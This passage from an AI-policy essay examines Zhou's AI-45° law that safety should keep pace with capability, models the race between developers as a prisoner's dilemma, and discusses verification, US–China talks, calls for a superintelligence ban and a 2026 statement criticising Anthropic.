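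Still, several senior Chinese scientists have asked for restraint without being ostracized. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. So did Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who is now among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In September 2026 the investor Zhang Hongjiang told Yicai Global that people should put more energy into testing models "rather than expanding the boundaries of model capabilities".

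None of them got a slowdown, and Huang has since moved towards Zhou's position. Asked whether capability and safety conflict, he said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. He has also called for investing as much in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it, though he doubted this was achievable. Logogram adds that Huang's academy has itself produced little safety research.

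As the political reply argues, a principle like Zhou's can probably reach people who would reject a pause. The value of reaching them depends on what they do after agreeing. Gao Wen, for example, could accept nearly everything in Zhou's speech and still oppose every measure that would make a developer wait.

The best reply is that the law, if enforced, would slow any developer whose safety lags behind its capability. Suppose capability rises by 20 points a year on Zhou's chart, and researchers can't raise safety by more than 5 however much money they get. To keep the two rising at the same rate, a developer must cut its progress on capability to a quarter. If capability starts at 60 and safety at 20, and the law also requires them to be level, the developer must stop work on capability for eight years. Enforced this way, the law would be stricter than most proposals for a pause, and certainly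 stricter than a six-month one.

The texts only partly support such a strict reading. Zhou said in 2024 that development must not stay below the line for long, which would require slowing capability if safety can't speed up. But he never drew that conclusion, and in his interview with Fan and Jiang he warned against standing still for the sake of safety. Yang and colleagues write that capability and safety should "ideally" advance in parallel. A regulator could find some support in the speech for using the law to stop a training run, but the speech gives a company at least as much support for continuing it.

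### A race between two developers

A developer that agrees with the strict reading still has a reason not to follow it alone. Imagine two companies, A and B, that share a market worth 14 points. Each can either race or keep to the 45° line by holding back new models until its safety work is ready.

If both companies race or neither does, they split the market and each get 7 points' worth of customers. If only one races, its better models attract 12 points' worth and leave the other with 2. Racing also makes a serious accident more likely, which would hurt the whole industry, so each company that races subtracts 2 points from both companies' totals.

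| | B keeps to the line | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the line | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| A races | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Both companies prefer 7 points each to 3 points each. But if B keeps to the line, A gets 10 points by racing and 7 by holding back. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore gets 3 more points by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

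People inside the industry describe their situation similarly. Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes models run fast on chips. Liu expects AI to match him at this work within a year. He reasons that if he slacked off, other companies' models would still improve and end his career, so he has no choice but to join the arms race. Liu fears losing his job rather than a catastrophe, but he faces the same choice between the two rows of the table.

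Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes a version of this argument that he often hears about countries. It says that America must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. A Chinese official could swap the countries' names and find the argument just as convincing. Each company in the example would race even if it wanted both to stop, so China's refusal to slow down alone is poor evidence that it would refuse to slow down together with America.

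A company does better by racing in this example only because it gains 5 points from customers and bears just 2 points of the added risk. If it put its own share of the risk at 6 points, it would stop even if its rival didn't. Persuading developers that the danger is large could therefore get them to stop without any agreement. Persuasion may be difficult at the moment, since jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

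Keeping to the line might also set developers back less than they fear. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures have a negligible effect on the race, so small that it isn't clear whether they help or hurt. If a company that held back lost 1 point of customers instead of 5, racing would gain it 1 point and lose it 2, so neither company would race. A loss that small is plausible for safeguards that developers already know how to build, such as tests and filters. It is much less plausible when a developer has to wait for researchers to solve a problem that nobody yet understands, which is when keeping to the 45° line would make the most difference.

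The law by itself changes none of these numbers. The two companies already know its main point, that they would both be better off keeping to the line. Yang and colleagues are right to call AI safety a global public good, but people usually supply too little of a public good because everyone benefits whether or not they contribute. Company A does 4 points of damage when it races and bears only half of it. If the total included harm to everybody outside the industry, the company's share would be much less than half.

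### What verification and agreement would change

Suppose the two companies sign an agreement to keep to the line, with a fine for breaking it. If *p* is the chance that an inspector catches a company racing and *F* is the fine, a company that races while the other complies can expect

10 − *pF*

points, against 7 for complying. Complying is better as long as *pF* is more than 3. If inspectors catch every violation, any fine above 3 points is enough. If they catch half, it has to be above 6, and if they catch one in ten, above 30, which is more than the whole market is worth. Good verification makes moderate penalties sufficient.

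Governments can't easily fine each other, so the penalty for breaking an international agreement is often that the other side stops complying too. Suppose the two developers choose again every three months. A developer that cheats gets 10 points a quarter instead of 7 until the other notices, and 3 instead of 7 after that. If the other notices within a quarter, the cheater gains 3 points and then loses 4 a quarter, so it is worse off by the end of the second quarter. If the other takes a year to notice, the cheater gains 12 points, and it takes three quarters of renewed racing to lose them.

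This threat works only if there are later quarters in which to carry it out. Some people fear that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one. That possibility makes an agreement more valuable but also harder to keep, because a developer that believed it could gain a permanent lead might cheat even if it expected its rival to notice quickly.

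Compliance with the 45° line would be hard to verify, because the parties would first have to agree on how to score capability and safety. Computing power is easier to measure. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarises a paper in which the research organisation RAND advises the United States to develop ways of seeing how much computing power others are using, along with technology to verify possible agreements. RAND isn't proposing a halt, since it also wants America to keep a geopolitical advantage, but the same tools would work for verifying one.

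Inspectors could also test models for particular dangerous abilities. The Straits Times reports that China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic advocates. But China's standards let developers commission safety assessments from outsiders, and they envisage outside bodies testing and auditing open models. China's habit of releasing models openly would help, because foreign inspectors could download them. However, this would reveal nothing about models still in training, where a race would show first.

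Lee reports that the September 2026 summit in Washington produced a US–China dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither side agreed to slow down. Trump said afterwards that he still intended to outpace China. After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, he said the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's record of the meeting gives few details. The incident channel might stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not change the incentives to race.

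A more encouraging precedent came in November 2024, when, as MIRI notes, Xi publicly agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. But neither side had much to gain by breaking that promise, whereas an agreement to keep safety in step with capability would require both to give up something they want.

### Calls for a halt and the November 2026 statement

Some people think developers should stop well before any such arrangement is in place. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The ban would apply to everyone but would allow work on less powerful systems.

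On Zhou's chart, such a ban would be a vertical wall at some high level of capability. A developer could keep improving safety below that level but couldn't cross the wall until safety was high enough. Zhou would also let a developer cross with matching safety, so the two positions agree about a superintelligence that people know to be safe. While nobody knows whether it is safe, a ban would make development wait for somebody to show that it is, whereas the AI-45° law lets development continue while safety work tries to catch up, provided the delay is short enough.

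The difference is very large if safety research is slow. According to MIRI, Yi Zeng said in April 2026 that there is no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. He had earlier told the UN Security Council that giving a superintelligence practical reasons to protect humankind might take decades. If so, a ban would last for decades. What Zhou would recommend in that case is unclear, because he objects both to ignoring danger and to standing still.

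*The MisAnthropic Statement* criticises Anthropic alone and does not propose a halt. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised the statement and published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They urge people to reject the company's attempt to gain power. In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) count more than 1,000 signatories and report that the share sale raised over $81 billion.

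The signatories disagree about what should happen instead. They include leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Judea Pearl, in whose honour Zhou named the causal ladder, also signed, but his signature is not evidence of his opinion of the AI-45° law. Because the coalition is so broad, its criticism of Anthropic is harder to dismiss as one faction's complaint, but the signatures cannot be counted as support for a halt.

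Good evidence supports the charge of racing. The Future of Life Institute points out that Anthropic reported in its share-sale filing that Claude writes over 90% of its code, and that Anthropic describes self-improvement to investors as a competitive advantage. In February, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause. But Anthropic has the same problem as company A, and its rivals are racing too, as acknowledged in the statement's preamble.

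The accusation about lobbying may be the most damaging, because a company that races only because it is trapped should want rules that bind everyone and so release it. The institute says that Anthropic refused to back a California safety bill until legislators removed key provisions, and that many experts think Anthropic's own draft bill is too weak. However, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked AI laboratories, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced its training delay. A company can have good reasons to object to a particular bill, but it invites suspicion if it asks for coordination and then opposes many of the ways to enforce it.

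Part of the same criticism applies to Shanghai AI Laboratory, because Zhou also leads the development of large models while warning that AI might turn on people. The charge of hypocrisy fits him less well than it fits Anthropic, which promised to pause and then withdrew the promise, but only because Zhou never made such a promise.

### Whether any developer has slowed down

No developer appears to have said that it slowed down because of the AI-45° law. In the two clearest recent delays, Z.AI postponed the release of its GLM-5.3 weights and Anthropic postponed its next training run, but both companies gave other reasons. Both did roughly what Zhou recommends without citing him.

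Trivium China reported in June 2026 that Zhou had complained that guardrails come late. His complaint is fairly good evidence that the law had not changed how most developers work, because he has every reason to report progress if he sees it.

A developer might have delayed a release without explaining why, and Chinese companies publish little about such decisions. The law may also have had more influence on how much safety research people do than on how fast they build models, at least at Shanghai AI Laboratory.

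A slowdown should be easiest to find at the laboratory itself, since Zhou directs it. In July 2026 it launched the platform 书生·端砚, which is meant to take scientists from a hypothesis to a physical experiment. Fan and Jiang describe it as the central product so far of a programme named after Mount Everest. There is no report of the laboratory holding back an Intern model until its safety work caught up.
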